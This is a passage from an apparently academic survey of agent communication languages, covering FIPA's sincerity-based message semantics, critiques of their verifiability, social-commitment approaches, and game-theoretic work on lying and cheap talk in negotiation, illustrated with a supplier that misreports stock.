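In a footnote to the definitions of *confirm* and *disconfirm*, FIPA accepts that an agent might sometimes not want to be sincere, "for example to protect confidential information", but places such cases outside the current scope of the specification. In a note on *accept-proposal*, it likewise leaves to a future extension the case of negotiators who may not fully intend their opening bids, and may offer one price while being ready to accept another. Researchers on the contract net, a protocol for awarding tasks by inviting bids, had already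 begun to study such strategic bidding. Both kinds of case are ordinary in a market, where suppliers commonly open high and keep their lowest price to themselves.

The definitions make it awkward even to keep a secret honestly. If the buyer's agent asks for the supplier's lowest price, the supplier's agent can send *refuse*, which FIPA recommends for an agent that does not want another to know what it believes. But the formula for *refuse* requires the sender to believe that the requested act is not feasible. The supplier's agent knows its lowest price and believes that the buyer does not, so it meets every precondition for revealing the price. Taken literally, the formula makes this refusal insincere. The specification's prose allows an agent to refuse because the requester lacks permission, but *inform* has no precondition about permission.

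The definitions handle intermediaries better. With the *proxy* act, a supplier can ask a marketplace's agent to pass a stock figure to buyers. In the standard form, the marketplace's agent must itself believe the figure before sending it as an *inform*, so it vouches for the figure. FIPA also describes a weaker form, in which the agent reports only that the supplier wants the buyers informed of the figure. A buyer can therefore tell from the message whether the marketplace claims to believe the figure or is just relaying it, which would matter if the goods didn't arrive.

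An agent that claims to conform to the standard must behave according to these definitions. FIPA admitted that it had not solved the problem of how to test whether an agent does. It also let developers represent beliefs and intentions however they liked, including implicitly in the programming assumptions of a simple Java program. Each developer therefore decided what counted as a belief, as with KQML. Munindar Singh and Michael Wooldridge made this difficulty central to their criticism of such definitions.

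### Agreement as a report of intention

One of Sadek and colleagues' complaints about KQML was that it seemed to have no commissives, the class of speech acts that includes promising, accepting a proposal and agreeing to a request. They doubted that agents could communicate robustly without these acts or some other way to express intentions. Their own solution was to let an agent inform another of what it intends, and FIPA's definitions of agreement follow the same approach. Let *d* be the supplier's delivery of 50 boxes and *c* a condition, such as the price:

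```
⟨s, agree(r, d, c)⟩            ≡  ⟨s, inform(r, Iₛ Done(d, c))⟩
⟨r, accept-proposal(s, d, c)⟩  ≡  ⟨r, inform(s, Iᵣ Done(d, c))⟩
⟨s, propose(r, d, c)⟩          ≡  ⟨s, inform(r, Iᵣ Done(d, c) ⇒ Iₛ Done(d, c))⟩
```

The sign ≡ means that the two sides are the same act. When the supplier's agent agrees, it informs the retailer's agent that it intends to deliver once the condition holds. When the supplier's agent makes a proposal, it informs the retailer's agent that it will intend to deliver on certain terms if the retailer's agent intends it to. When the retailer's agent accepts the proposal, it informs the supplier's agent that it intends the supplier to deliver on those terms. Each act inherits the preconditions and rational effect of *inform*, with a statement about intentions in place of φ.

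These definitions treat a promise as a description of the promiser's mind, like the detective's list in Anscombe's example rather than the shopper's. A supplier that agrees to deliver and then doesn't has at worst misdescribed its plans, and if it changed its mind later, the description was accurate when given. Austin had rejected this view of promising.

FIPA describes an intention as a kind of commitment, but the agent is "self-committed" and has no obligation to anyone else. Once it believes that delivery is impossible, it may drop the goal, and the definition of *agree* does not require it to tell the retailer. Smith and Cohen's joint goals did require this. When the supplier sells the boxes to a higher bidder on Thursday, its agent gives up a goal it could still achieve. That departs from FIPA's account of how intentions work, but it breaks no obligation to the retailer, because *agree*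 never created one.

Obligations do appear in some of the prose. *Request-when* asks an agent to act as soon as some condition becomes true, such as reordering when stock runs low. FIPA writes that the receiving agent should either refuse or take on a commitment, and should send a *refuse* if it later decides that it cannot honour that commitment. The formula includes only the requesting agent's intentions, so a developer who implemented it exactly would not represent the receiving agent's commitment.

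Reducing agreement to *inform* also lets the retailer's agent rely more fully on what the supplier's agent says about its plans than on the stock figure it reports, even though the stock figure is easier to check. Sincerity is assumed in both cases. When the supplier's agent reports 50 boxes, the retailer's agent may conclude only that the supplier's agent believes the figure, and must still judge whether its records are reliable. When the supplier's agent agrees to deliver, Property 5 leads to the conclusion that it believes it intends to deliver. Since agents in this logic are never wrong about their own intentions, the retailer's agent may conclude that the supplier's agent does intend to deliver, without having to judge its reliability.

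### Buying plums from an insincere supplier

FIPA illustrates negotiation with a sale of 50 boxes of plums. The buyer's agent sends a call for proposals, *cfp*, asking for a price below $10, and the seller's agent proposes $5. Suppose the seller has only 30 boxes, does not intend to find any more, and wants to be paid for 50. The buyer's agent accepts the proposal and pays. The seller's agent then sends a *failure* message that falsely blames a broken-down lorry.

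| Message | What the receiving agent may conclude | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| *cfp*, from the retailer | The retailer does not know the price and wants to be told | Yes |
| *propose*, from the supplier | The supplier wants the retailer to believe the offer (Property 4) | Yes |
| | The supplier believes that it will intend to sell 50 boxes at $5 if the retailer wants it to (Property 5) | **No** |
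| *accept-proposal*, from the retailer | The retailer intends the supplier to sell it 50 boxes at $5 | Yes |
| *failure*, from the supplier | The supplier has not delivered the 50 boxes | Yes |
| | The supplier believes that the lorry broke down | **No** |
| | The supplier had intended to deliver 50 boxes | **No** |
| | Delivering 50 boxes was feasible when the supplier tried | **No** |

The *cfp* commits the retailer to very little. Formally it is a question about the terms on which the supplier would sell, and FIPA notes that an agent can use it just to check whether another is available. A rival supplier could use it to collect prices.

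Property 4 leads to a correct inference about the dishonest proposal, because a liar does want to be believed. Property 5 causes the problem. The retailer's agent makes another false inference after sending its acceptance. If it assumes that the acceptance arrived and that the supplier's agent believed it, it can conclude from this and the earlier proposal that the supplier now intends to deliver 50 boxes. It pays on that basis.

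The *failure* message makes matters worse because it covers much more than the missing boxes. By definition, the sender informs the receiver that it had intended the action, that the action was feasible and that an attempt failed. One false message about a lorry therefore lets the retailer's agent conclude that the supplier acted in good faith. An agent that reasoned strictly by the standard would attribute the shortfall to bad luck and might well order from the same supplier again.

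If the retailer's staff discover the truth, their agent can use *disconfirm* to contradict the story about the lorry. It can also request the missing boxes or a refund, and the supplier's agent can refuse. The only act that FIPA requires every conforming agent to implement is *not-understood*, which an agent sends when it cannot make sense of a message, for example because it does not recognise the vocabulary. That helps two honest agents sort out a misunderstanding, but the library has no act for claiming that another agent has broken an agreement.

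## The argument over compliance and the turn to public commitments, 1997 to 2013

In February 1997 the group behind KQML commented on FIPA's draft language. Its main complaint was that the definitions of messages included a theory of how agents think. The draft assumed that an agent keeps a goal until it has achieved it or believes it cannot. The group described an agent with little memory that discards its newest goals when its list is full, and asked whether such an agent would comply. It also asked what would stop a "pessimistic" agent from routinely dropping goals because it never expected to achieve them. A supplier's agent built that way could accept every order, conclude that it could not fill them and deliver nothing, without breaking the draft's rules.

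The group also noted that only the draft's principle of helpful behaviour obliged an agent to answer a question, and that other companies' agents might not follow that principle. It recommended a less demanding standard until people had more experience with agents.

### A rule that nobody can check

Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, raised a more basic objection in 1998. He argued that a standard is useless if nobody can test compliance with it, and that definitions based on mental states make such a test impossible. When an exchange between two companies' agents breaks down, people should be able to use the standard to work out which agent violated it.

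His example was an agent that sends the message "it is raining". To decide whether the agent believes this, an inspector might look in its code for a list of beliefs that includes "raining". But most programs have no such list, and two programs with identical lists can behave differently if the rest of their code differs. If the inspector doesn't require a list, anyone can claim anything about what the agent believes. Compliance then depends on how the designer describes the program, and a comment in the code saying that the program is correct would be enough to make it compliant.

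Singh also objected to the sincerity rules that FIPA had taken from ARCOL. The rules suited a program that dealt with a single user, but he concluded that they made the language unusable for commerce or negotiation, where agents may be insincere.

Even honest traders would have trouble with the rules. Suppose two agents have agreed on a price and one closes the negotiation by saying, "Okay, so the price is $5." In ARCOL the agent cannot send this message, because an agent may inform another only of something that the other does not already believe. FIPA's *confirm* and *disconfirm* don't help, since they are for a receiver that is unsure or disagrees. Yet repeating agreed terms is an easy way to catch misunderstandings. If the supplier's agent had repeated "50 boxes, leaving our warehouse by Friday", the retailer would have noticed on Monday that there was confusion about the date.

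Answering one of Singh's objections would not answer the other. Agents that never lied would still be unable to prove that they complied. And a perfect test of belief would show that a supplier was breaking the rules whenever it opened with a price it didn't expect to get.

### Compliance as a problem about programs

Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, restated the difficulty as a formal problem. If the definition of *inform* requires the sender to believe the content, that requirement is a specification for the sender's program, like any other specification that programmers have to meet. The problem is then:

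```
Given:    a program π, and a language in which
          each message m has a meaning ⟦m⟧
Decide:   does π satisfy the conditions in ⟦m⟧
          whenever it sends m?
```

A language is verifiable if some procedure can always determine, from the text of an agent's program, whether the agent conforms to the language's semantics. In a later paper, *Semantic Issues in the Verification of Agent Communication Languages* (2000), Wooldridge described the aim as a semantics that lets an independent observer determine whether an agent conforms.

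By this measure, neither KQML nor FIPA's language was verifiable in practice. FIPA wrote its definitions in a logic so expressive that no procedure can settle every question posed in it. In *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, Wooldridge (1999) pointed out the more basic problem that nobody knew how to assign FIPA's kind of beliefs and intentions to an ordinary program, so there was nothing definite to check.

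Wooldridge showed that verification becomes possible when the meanings of messages refer to the states of programs. In the 1998 paper he gave two examples of such languages. Verification is co-NP-complete for both, so it can be done, but the running time of every known procedure can grow exponentially with the size of the program.

The 1999 paper shows how this works. An agent's state consists of the values in its memory and its current position in its code. The agent *knows* a statement if the statement is true in every situation in which the agent would be in that same state. An agent may send *inform* only if it knows the content, and may send *refrain* only if it knows that it will not perform some action until a given condition holds. Wooldridge gives this small program as an example, here in slightly simplified notation:

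```
0:  x := 5
1:  if x = 5 then go to 3
2:  inform(x ≠ 5)
3:  refrain(inform(x > 6), until x = 7)
4:  if x > 6 then go to 7
5:  x := x + 1
6:  go to 4
7:  inform(x > 6)
```

Line 2 would send a false statement, but the program always skips it because x is 5. In line 3 the program commits not to announce that x is greater than 6 until x equals 7. It adds 1 to x until x reaches 7, and then makes the announcement. Anyone with the code can therefore prove that every message the program sends obeys the rules.

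For a retailer, the first difficulty with this method is getting the supplier's code and confirming that the supplier actually runs it. Another is that x is part of the program and may not match what is in the warehouse. In this logic, an agent can know only what is true, so an honest agent that reads an out-of-date database breaks the rule for *inform* just as a liar does. The method is more useful for promises. An agent may send the language's *commit* message only if it knows that it will perform the action in time. A program that would sell the boxes to a higher bidder on Thursday could not satisfy that rule on Monday, and an inspector could find the branch of the code that makes the sale.

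### The case for keeping beliefs and intentions

Some researchers thought FIPA's approach was worth repairing. In *A Formal Framework for Agent Interaction Semantics*, Paurobally, Cunningham and Jennings say that the charge of unverifiability can be contested, but do not contest it there. They defend belief and intention as useful idealisations that let a designer reason about the information inside an agent. Singh had conceded much of this, accepting that designers might use beliefs and intentions to build their own agents, provided they did not expect to know such details about anyone else's. The dispute was therefore mainly about what a public standard could require.

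Paurobally and colleagues simplified FIPA's definitions. They dropped the condition that had ruled out "so the price is $5", arguing that avoiding redundant messages is a custom of human conversation. They also corrected *accept-proposal*, which FIPA's definition allowed an agent to send even if nobody had made a proposal. Most importantly, they moved the assumptions that agents are sincere, trusting and cooperative into separate axioms, which designers could relax for less friendly settings.

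Using all these axioms, they proved that bidding under the contract net protocol always ends. But the proof assumes that every message arrives and uses the cooperation axiom to guarantee that agents reply, so it does not cover a contractor that gains by keeping the manager waiting.

Others tried to automate the checking. In *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems*, Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues (2006) presented MABLE, a programming language in which each agent has an explicit set of beliefs. A tool called a model checker searches every possible run of the program for one that violates a stated claim. In their test, two agents each held three beliefs and picked one at random to send to the other. The checker confirmed that whenever the first agent said that a equals 10, it believed it. The claim failed after Wooldridge and colleagues deleted the line that gave the agent that belief and allowed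 it to send messages without checking its beliefs first.

MABLE thus did what Singh had said could not be done for agents in general, by requiring programmers to use a language in which "believe" has an exact meaning. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011), in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming Language*, took a similar approach with AgentSpeak, another language with explicit beliefs and plans. They acknowledge that their definitions formally apply only to AgentSpeak agents. Old software inside an agent "wrapper", which a supplier's stock system might well be, has no precise beliefs to check.

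Such checks can help a company find mistakes in its own agents, or help an inspector to whom the company has given its code. They are less effective against a company that wants to deceive. In MABLE, an agent's beliefs are whatever its programmer's *assert* statements put in its belief set. A supplier with 30 boxes could assert that there are 50, and its agent would pass the sincerity test while giving every buyer the false number.

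### Commitments on a public record

Singh proposed instead to define a message by the obligations it creates between agents. In an auction, raising a hand counts as a bid whatever the person was thinking, and a winning bidder owes the price. Messages could work the same way if agents and observers agreed beforehand on what each message commits its sender to.

An obligation of this kind is called a social commitment. In the standard form given by Chopra, Artikis and colleagues (2013), in *Research Directions in Agent Communication*, it has four parts, which one can write as

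```
C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)
```

The debtor is committed to the creditor to bring about the result if the condition comes to hold. When the supplier offers to deliver 50 boxes by Friday in return for payment, the offer creates C(supplier, retailer, price paid, boxes delivered by Friday). Once the retailer has paid, the commitment no longer depends on anything. The record of commitments then changes as follows:

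- The debtor **creates** a commitment by sending a message that counts as making one.
- The debtor **discharges** it by bringing about the result.
- The debtor **cancels** it by withdrawing. The rules of the market may forbid this, or allow it only if the debtor takes on another commitment, such as a refund. Singh calls a rule of this kind a metacommitment.
- The creditor **releases** the debtor by giving up the claim.
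- The debtor **violates** it if the deadline passes with the condition met, the result missing, and no release or permitted cancellation.

Commitments can cover claims about facts as well as promises. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh borrows the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea that a speaker implicitly claims that the message is true, that it is sincere and that the speaker is justified in sending it. Singh turns each claim into a commitment, the first two to the receiver and the third to the group in which both agents operate.

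| Claim | "We have 50 boxes" commits the supplier to | "We will deliver by Friday" commits the supplier to |
|---|---|---|
| True | there being 50 boxes | delivering by Friday |
| Sincere | believing that there are 50 | intending to deliver |
| Justified | having reason to know what it says | being able to do what it promises |

The language still includes sincerity, but a lie is no longer a contradiction, as it was in FIPA's logic. An agent that lies still informs the receiver, and in doing so it commits to being sincere and breaks that commitment, much as Austin's speaker who promises insincerely still makes a promise. Singh admits that the receiver may never detect the breach unless the sender reveals it, for instance by making contradictory statements at about the same time.

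Marco Colombetti and Nicoletta Fornara similarly treat a commitment as an object that a message creates. The commitment has a content and a condition, each of which becomes true or false within a set period. A program watching the exchange can therefore tell when a promise to deliver "by Friday" has failed.

Pınar Yolum and Singh used commitments to specify whole conversations, which they called commitment machines. A commitment machine specifies how each message changes the agents' commitments, whereas a conventional protocol lists the permitted order of messages. Agents can act in any order as long as no commitment is still open at the end. For example, a supplier that trusts an old customer could ship first and send the price afterwards, which would violate a protocol with a fixed sequence of request, offer, acceptance and payment.

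### The missing boxes, with commitments

The retailer's order produces this record, in which "true" marks a commitment with no condition:

| Event | Effect on the record |
|---|---|
| The retailer asks for 50 boxes by Friday | No commitment to deliver |
| The supplier states that it has 50 boxes | Creates C(supplier, retailer, true, 50 boxes in stock) |
| The supplier offers delivery by Friday at a stated price | Creates C(supplier, retailer, price paid, boxes delivered by Friday) |
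| The retailer accepts | Creates C(retailer, supplier, true, price paid) |
| The retailer pays | Discharges the retailer's commitment and makes the supplier's delivery commitment unconditional |
| Friday ends without a delivery | The supplier violates its delivery commitment |

An observer needs only the messages, proof of payment and evidence of whether the boxes arrived. It does not need the supplier's code, which the supplier may want to keep as a trade secret. The commitment also survives Thursday's sale to a higher bidder, unlike Smith and Cohen's joint goal or the intention behind FIPA's *agree*. The supplier still owes 50 boxes and can avoid a violation by finding them elsewhere before the deadline.

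The record shows that the supplier failed to deliver, which may be enough for a refund. But it doesn't show why, and the buyer needs to know that to decide whether to order again.

Two honest agents can also disagree about the record itself. Suppose the supplier withdraws its offer just as the retailer accepts it, and the two messages cross. The retailer logs the acceptance first and concludes that the supplier is committed, while the supplier logs the withdrawal first and concludes that it is not. Chopra and Singh worked out rules for updating commitments that avoid this kind of miscoordination when messages are delayed.

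### What commitments leave unsettled

The commitment about stock is harder to enforce than the one about delivery. If the warehouse holds 30 boxes, the supplier violates the stock commitment as soon as it makes it, but nobody can tell this from the messages without someone counting the boxes. The commitment gives the retailer grounds for complaint if the truth comes out, but doesn't help anyone discover it.

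Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis, who contributed to the 2013 paper with Chopra, doubt that an assertion is an obligation. When someone says that the meat ought to be ready because it has been in the oven for 90 minutes, "ought" expresses an expectation, not a duty. They think an assertion ought to be true in this sense, as a reliable sign of how things are, whereas a promise places a duty on the speaker. Singh responds by recognising two types of commitment, one to the truth of a claim and one to an action. Both positions preserve the difference between the detective's list, which records what the shopper buys, and the shopper's list, which guides what he buys. In practice, a supplier can still act to make up for a late delivery, but cannot do anything on Friday to make a false stock figure for Monday true.

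Frank Dignum, another co-author, objects that commitments only move the problem, because nothing in the theory connects an agent's commitments with what it later does. Amit Chopra replies that commitments were never meant to provide that connection. They let everyone know what to expect and recognize when an agent has fallen short. Whether the agent then faces a penalty, a warning or nothing is a separate matter, and any penalty needs a prior standard of compliance. Chopra seems right about this, but a supplier that expects no penalty still has little reason to turn down Thursday's better offer.

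Jamal Bentahar adds that an agent can settle all its commitments and still misbehave by using unauthorised means or breaking rules it never agreed to. For example, a supplier's agent might settle its commitment to a retailer by shipping 50 boxes when its owner has set a limit of 20.

### Institutions as judges

Several of these researchers proposed electronic institutions to supply what commitments lacked. An electronic institution is a set of rules, enforced or at least monitored by software, that agents accept when they enter a market. Fornara and Colombetti's version defines roles and what the holder of each has the power to do, must do and must not do. For example, an auctioneer's agent can open an auction by announcing that it is open, but the same message from a bidder's agent has no effect, just as Austin's passer-by failed to name the ship. The institution can also penalize broken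 commitments or share information about agents' reputations, though Fornara and Colombetti accept that it cannot force an independent agent to keep its commitments.

In 1998 Singh had sketched rules for a small market of this type. Sellers must answer requests for prices and honour a quoted price if the buyer replies in time. Buyers' cheques must not bounce. A seller must also quote every buyer the same price within a given period, a rule Singh offered as a form of sincerity. An observer that sees the quotes sent to all the buyers can check this rule without knowing what the seller believes. But the rule covers only a small part of honesty. A seller can obey it while quoting everyone the same price for goods it does not have. The rule also forbids discounts for loyal customers, which need not be dishonest.

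An institution also needs evidence from outside the conversation. If the supplier reports that it delivered and the retailer denies it, the software has two conflicting messages and no way to check the loading bay. Someone has to decide whether to trust the carrier's receipt. Fornara and Colombetti list further open problems, including how agents should enter and leave an institution and what happens when two institutions regulate the same action. The rules for leaving matter in a market with dishonest sellers because a supplier that can leave after a violation and return under a new name has little to fear from a bad reputation.

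Paurobally, Cunningham and Jennings (2004), in *Verifying the Contract Net Protocol*, criticised the whole approach as too centralised. They also thought it too narrow, because it concentrated on making and fulfilling agreements and neglected agents that only share information. Such agents were KQML's original users, and they have less need for a third party to settle disputes. The complaint about centralisation is more serious for traders, who must find an institution that neither side controls and that can see enough of their dealings to settle disputes.

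### The end of FIPA and the 2013 agenda

Around 2001 or 2002, FIPA invited proposals for a language based on publicly observable facts instead of mental states. Jones and Colombetti both responded, and according to Jones and Artikis, some leading members of FIPA were enthusiastic. But FIPA did not follow up, and the definitions based on belief and intention became the standard.

FIPA dissolved in 2005, and an IEEE standards committee took over its work. Several programming platforms had adopted FIPA's specifications, but the language never won the commercial support its founders had hoped for. Even its adopters left out the semantics that Singh and Wooldridge had criticised. JADE, a widely known platform for building agents in Java, provided FIPA's message types without implementing their semantics, so an agent could label a message *inform* regardless of what its records contained. Chopra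 and colleagues think this omission probably reflects how hard the definitions were to implement.

The nine researchers who published the agenda in 2013 agreed that communication between independently built agents needs a semantics based on social concepts, that FIPA's semantics is unsuitable for open systems, and that commitments are an important part of the replacement. Most of them had helped to develop the social approach, so their verdict was not neutral. But they described the impact of the research as "somewhat muted" and wrote that the community had failed to grow much. Researchers had used commitments to model car insurance claims, foreign exchange trades and the RosettaNet manufacturing standards, but software for putting commitments into practice was "conspicuously absent". Companies continued to describe their dealings with each other as sequences of messages and tasks, with no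 formal account of what each party owed.

Singh and Bentahar disagreed about what to do next. Singh now thought that researchers should stop looking for a general-purpose agent language. He pointed out that a price quote may be a report of the last trade on a stock exchange, a firm offer in a shop or the bid to beat in an auction, so a single definition of *inform* could not cover all three. He wanted each community of traders to define its own messages, using a shared method for stating what each message commits the sender to. Bentahar was more concerned that agents do not always tell the truth and may break their commitments. He urged his colleagues to use game theory to design protocols that would give agents a reason to be honest.

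## Research on agents with opposed goals, 1980 to 2005

Some computer scientists began applying game theory to agents in the 1980s. They assumed that each agent would say whatever served its owner, and looked for negotiation rules under which telling the truth served its owner best. Much of their work built on an earlier protocol for computers that shared an owner.

### The contract net

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, proposed a way for the computers in a network to share out work. A computer that has a task to hand out, called the manager, announces it. Other computers bid, and the manager awards the contract to the bidder it judges most suitable. Smith simulated this with a network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. One negotiation consists of these messages:

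| Message | Contents |
|---|---|
| Announcement, from node 25 to all nodes | The task is to gather signals. Bidders must have a sensor and be in area A. Bids must give the bidder's position and the name and type of each sensor. Bidding closes at 17:30 on 28 February 1979. |
| Bid, from node 42 to node 25 | The bidder's position, and three sensors: S1 and S2 of type S, and T1 of type T |
| Award, from node 25 to node 42 | Use sensors S1 and S2 |

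Bids are binding, so a node that wins several contracts has to queue them. If no node bids, the manager can ask the nodes to reply immediately. A node may then answer that it is busy, is ineligible or ranked the task too low.

The protocol does not check these answers or the list of sensors, and it didn't need to because all the nodes belonged to one system. A node that claimed a sensor it lacked would gain nothing and would spoil the map. Smith let nodes have different preferences. Managers preferred sensors spread across their area and contractors preferred the nearest manager, but the system's designer had chosen both preferences to make the network run well.

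The same messages are less reliable between companies. A contractor paid per job has a reason to list a sensor it does not have, and one waiting for a better offer has a reason to reply that it is busy.

### Bidding for profit and paying to withdraw

In 1993 Tuomas Sandholm adapted the contract net for delivery companies that could take over each other's deliveries for payment. Each company's agent worked out the marginal cost of a delivery, which is how much the company's total costs would rise if it took on that delivery. A carrier whose round costs $300 without a delivery and $450 with it has a marginal cost of $150, so it profits from any price above $150.

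This gave agents a reason to bid that did not depend on goodwill, but no reason to reveal their costs. If the carrier receives the price it bids and thinks its nearest rival needs $180, it does better to ask for $175 than $150.

In *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, Sandholm and Lesser observe that binding contracts do not accommodate future events, and that contracts listing every contingency are often impractical. Their "leveled commitment" contract lets either party withdraw by paying the other a penalty set in advance.

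Suppose the penalty in the retailer's contract is $600, and on Thursday another customer offers the supplier $1,000 more for the boxes. The supplier pays the penalty and is still $400 better off. If the missing boxes cost the retailer $500 in lost profit, the retailer still comes out $100 ahead, and a binding contract would have prevented both gains. If they cost the retailer $900, the penalty is too low to cover the loss, and the retailer is $300 worse off.

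The parties may also withdraw too rarely, because each hopes that the other will withdraw first and pay the penalty. Suppose the supplier has to decide first, and sees a one-in-five chance that the retailer will withdraw anyway. By waiting, the supplier might collect $600 and still sell to the other customer. If that customer offers *g* dollars more than the retailer, the supplier compares:

```
Withdraw now:   g − 600
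Wait:           0.2 × (g + 600)
```

Withdrawing is better only if *g* is more than $900. The supplier would therefore turn down an extra $800, even though accepting it would leave both parties better off if the retailer's loss was $500. *Algorithms for Optimizing Leveled Commitment Contracts* calls these inflated thresholds, and reports that the contracts improve efficiency despite them. In the earlier *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*, Sandholm and Lesser show that the option to withdraw can also make a deal worthwhile for both parties when no binding contract would be. These results assume that a party that withdraws pays the penalty. A supplier that could disappear without paying would ignore it.

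### Two postmen and a hidden letter

Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin studied lies told during negotiation and collected their results in a 1994 book, *Rules of Encounter*. They imagined representatives of rival companies meeting to agree on how their agents would negotiate. No company can control how the others program their agents, so a rule is stable only if each company benefits from following it.

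*Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) defines a task-oriented domain as a set of possible tasks, a list of agents and a cost *c*(X) for any set of tasks X. Adding tasks never lowers the cost. Each agent could do all its tasks alone, but agents may save effort by exchanging some. An agent's gain from a deal is the cost of its original tasks minus the cost of the tasks it does under the deal.

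Zlotkin and Rosenschein's main example is a pair of postmen. *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (1989) gives a version with a circular road that has eight stops, *a* to *h*, spaced one unit apart. The post office is at *a*, and both postmen must return there. Postman A has a letter for *b*, one unit away, and another for *f*, three units away in the other direction. Postman B has a letter for *e*, on the far side of the circle. Working alone, each would walk eight units.

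One trip around the circle delivers all three letters, so if both agents are honest, they toss a coin to decide who makes the trip. Each saves four units on average.

Now suppose A hides the letter for *b* and declares only the one for *f*, so that A appears to need a walk of six units. If the rules allow only fixed divisions of the letters, A can refuse to deliver B's letter, because going to *e* would lengthen that walk to eight. B has to walk eight units anyway and passes *f* on the way, so B takes both declared letters. A then secretly walks two units to *b* and back, saving six units instead of four, while B saves none.

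A different rule makes this lie unprofitable. One postman takes all the declared letters, and a weighted lottery decides which. The odds give both postmen the same expected saving, judged by what they declared. If *p* is the chance that A makes the trip, then:

```
A's declared saving:   6 − 8p
B's declared saving:   8 − 8(1 − p)  =  8p
Equal when:            p = 3/8
```

A still has to deliver the hidden letter. With probability 3/8, A walks the whole circle and drops it off on the way, and otherwise A makes the two-unit trip to *b*. A's average walk is 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25 units, so the lie leaves A slightly worse off than honesty:

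| | Both honest | A hides a letter, fixed division | A hides a letter, lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's average saving | 4 | 6 | 3.75 |
| B's average saving | 4 | 0 | 3 |

### Phantom and decoy tasks

An agent can also invent tasks. In another example from the 1989 paper, each postman has one letter for a shared address and one for an address that the other does not need to visit. If they are honest, they toss a coin to decide who takes both letters for the shared address and who delivers the other two, and each saves three units on average. But one postman, A, can claim to have another letter for a distant house beyond the shared address. The other, B, would not agree to go that far, so A gets the shared address for certain and saves four units. Nobody finds out that A never went to the distant house.

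Under the lottery, B might have to deliver this phantom letter and would ask A to hand it over. A therefore risks being caught, and a large enough penalty makes lying not worth the risk. The penalty works only if A cannot produce the letter. If A can write a note and put it in an envelope, it has what Rosenschein and Zlotkin called a decoy, and a penalty for missing letters does not deter the lie.

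Whether a lie can pay depends on how the costs of tasks combine:

| Type of domain | How costs combine | Lies that can pay with fixed divisions | Lies that can pay when a lottery gives one agent everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive, such as the postmen's rounds | Doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately | Hidden, phantom and decoy | Decoy, and phantom if the penalty is too small |
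| Concave, such as queries to a shared database | An extra task never adds more cost to a large set than to a smaller set within it | Hidden, phantom and decoy | None |
| Modular, such as faxes when only the connection costs money | Two sets together cost the sum of their separate costs, minus the cost of any overlap | Hidden | None |

In 1989 Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that no lie was both profitable and safe from discovery under this lottery, but they did not consider decoys. They also conjectured that the result would hold if the lottery could choose between other divisions of the tasks. The conjecture is false, because an agent can then benefit from hiding tasks even in modular domains.

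The proofs also rely on conditions that may not hold for a retailer. Both agents know the cost of every set of tasks, just as both postmen have the map. Each can verify whether the other has carried out its side of the deal, and the 1989 paper assumes that agents never break their commitments. It also treats each negotiation as a single event, so an agent's reputation has no effect. The lottery removes a reason to lie about which letters need delivering, but it would not stop a supplier from accepting payment and keeping the boxes.

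### How much talk can convey

Rosenschein and Zlotkin could discourage lying by changing the deals available to the agents. In cheap talk, a message affects the outcome only through what the receiver concludes from it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such messages can convey when the sender's and receiver's interests partly agree.

Suppose the supplier's agent has a forecast, *t*, of the fraction of a full lorryload the retailer could sell next week. The forecast is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The retailer's agent must choose an order, *a*, without seeing the forecast. The retailer wants *a* to equal *t*, while the supplier wants it to equal *t* + *b*, where the bias *b* is the extra amount the supplier would like to sell. Each side's loss is the squared difference between the actual order and the one it wants.

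If the retailer believed every forecast, the supplier would add *b* to each one. The retailer would learn to subtract *b*, the supplier would add more, and exact figures would stop being informative. Crawford and Sobel show that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the supplier in effect reveals only which of several ranges contains the forecast, and the retailer orders the midpoint of that range.

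Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, derives the ranges from the forecasts that lie on the boundary between two of them. At a boundary, the supplier must be indifferent between the two orders that the neighbouring messages would produce. Otherwise, it would also send the message it preferred for forecasts slightly on the other side. With *N* ranges, boundaries *t*ᵢ and orders *a*ᵢ, this gives:

```
Indifference at a boundary:   tᵢ + b = (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁) / 2
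Width of the ranges:          each is 4b wider than the one below it
Boundaries:                   tᵢ = i/N + 2b·i·(i − N)
Condition for N ranges:       2N(N − 1)b < 1
```

The last line is the condition that the lowest range must have positive width. *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026) derives the same boundaries for a more general version of the game.

Suppose *b* is 1/20, so the supplier wants to sell an extra twentieth of a lorryload. Three ranges are possible, because 2 × 3 × 2 × 1/20 is 0.6. Four are not, because 2 × 4 × 3 × 1/20 is 1.2. The three messages are:

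| Message | Forecast | Retailer's order |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

With a forecast of 0.40, the supplier would like an order of 0.45. The only larger order it could get by exaggerating is 0.73, which is further from 0.45 than the 0.30 it gets by reporting "medium". So it truthfully reports "medium". The ranges are wider at the top because the supplier is always tempted to overstate demand, which makes high reports less informative.

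As the bias *b* grows, the supplier can use fewer distinct messages. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives the limits on *b* as 1/24 for four messages, 1/12 for three and 1/4 for two. When *b* is exactly 1/4, the lower of two ranges would have zero width, so the supplier's message conveys nothing and the retailer always orders half a lorryload.

The supplier also suffers from this loss of information. With a bias of 1/20, its average loss is about 0.018 in the three-message equilibrium, but would be only 0.0025 if it could bind itself to report every forecast exactly. It would therefore commit to honesty before seeing the forecast if it could. Once it has seen the forecast, it is tempted to exaggerate, and the retailer knows this.

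*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) measures the honesty of language models against the same limit. A model that reliably conveys many more distinct ranges than the formula allows reveals more than a self-interested sender would in equilibrium.

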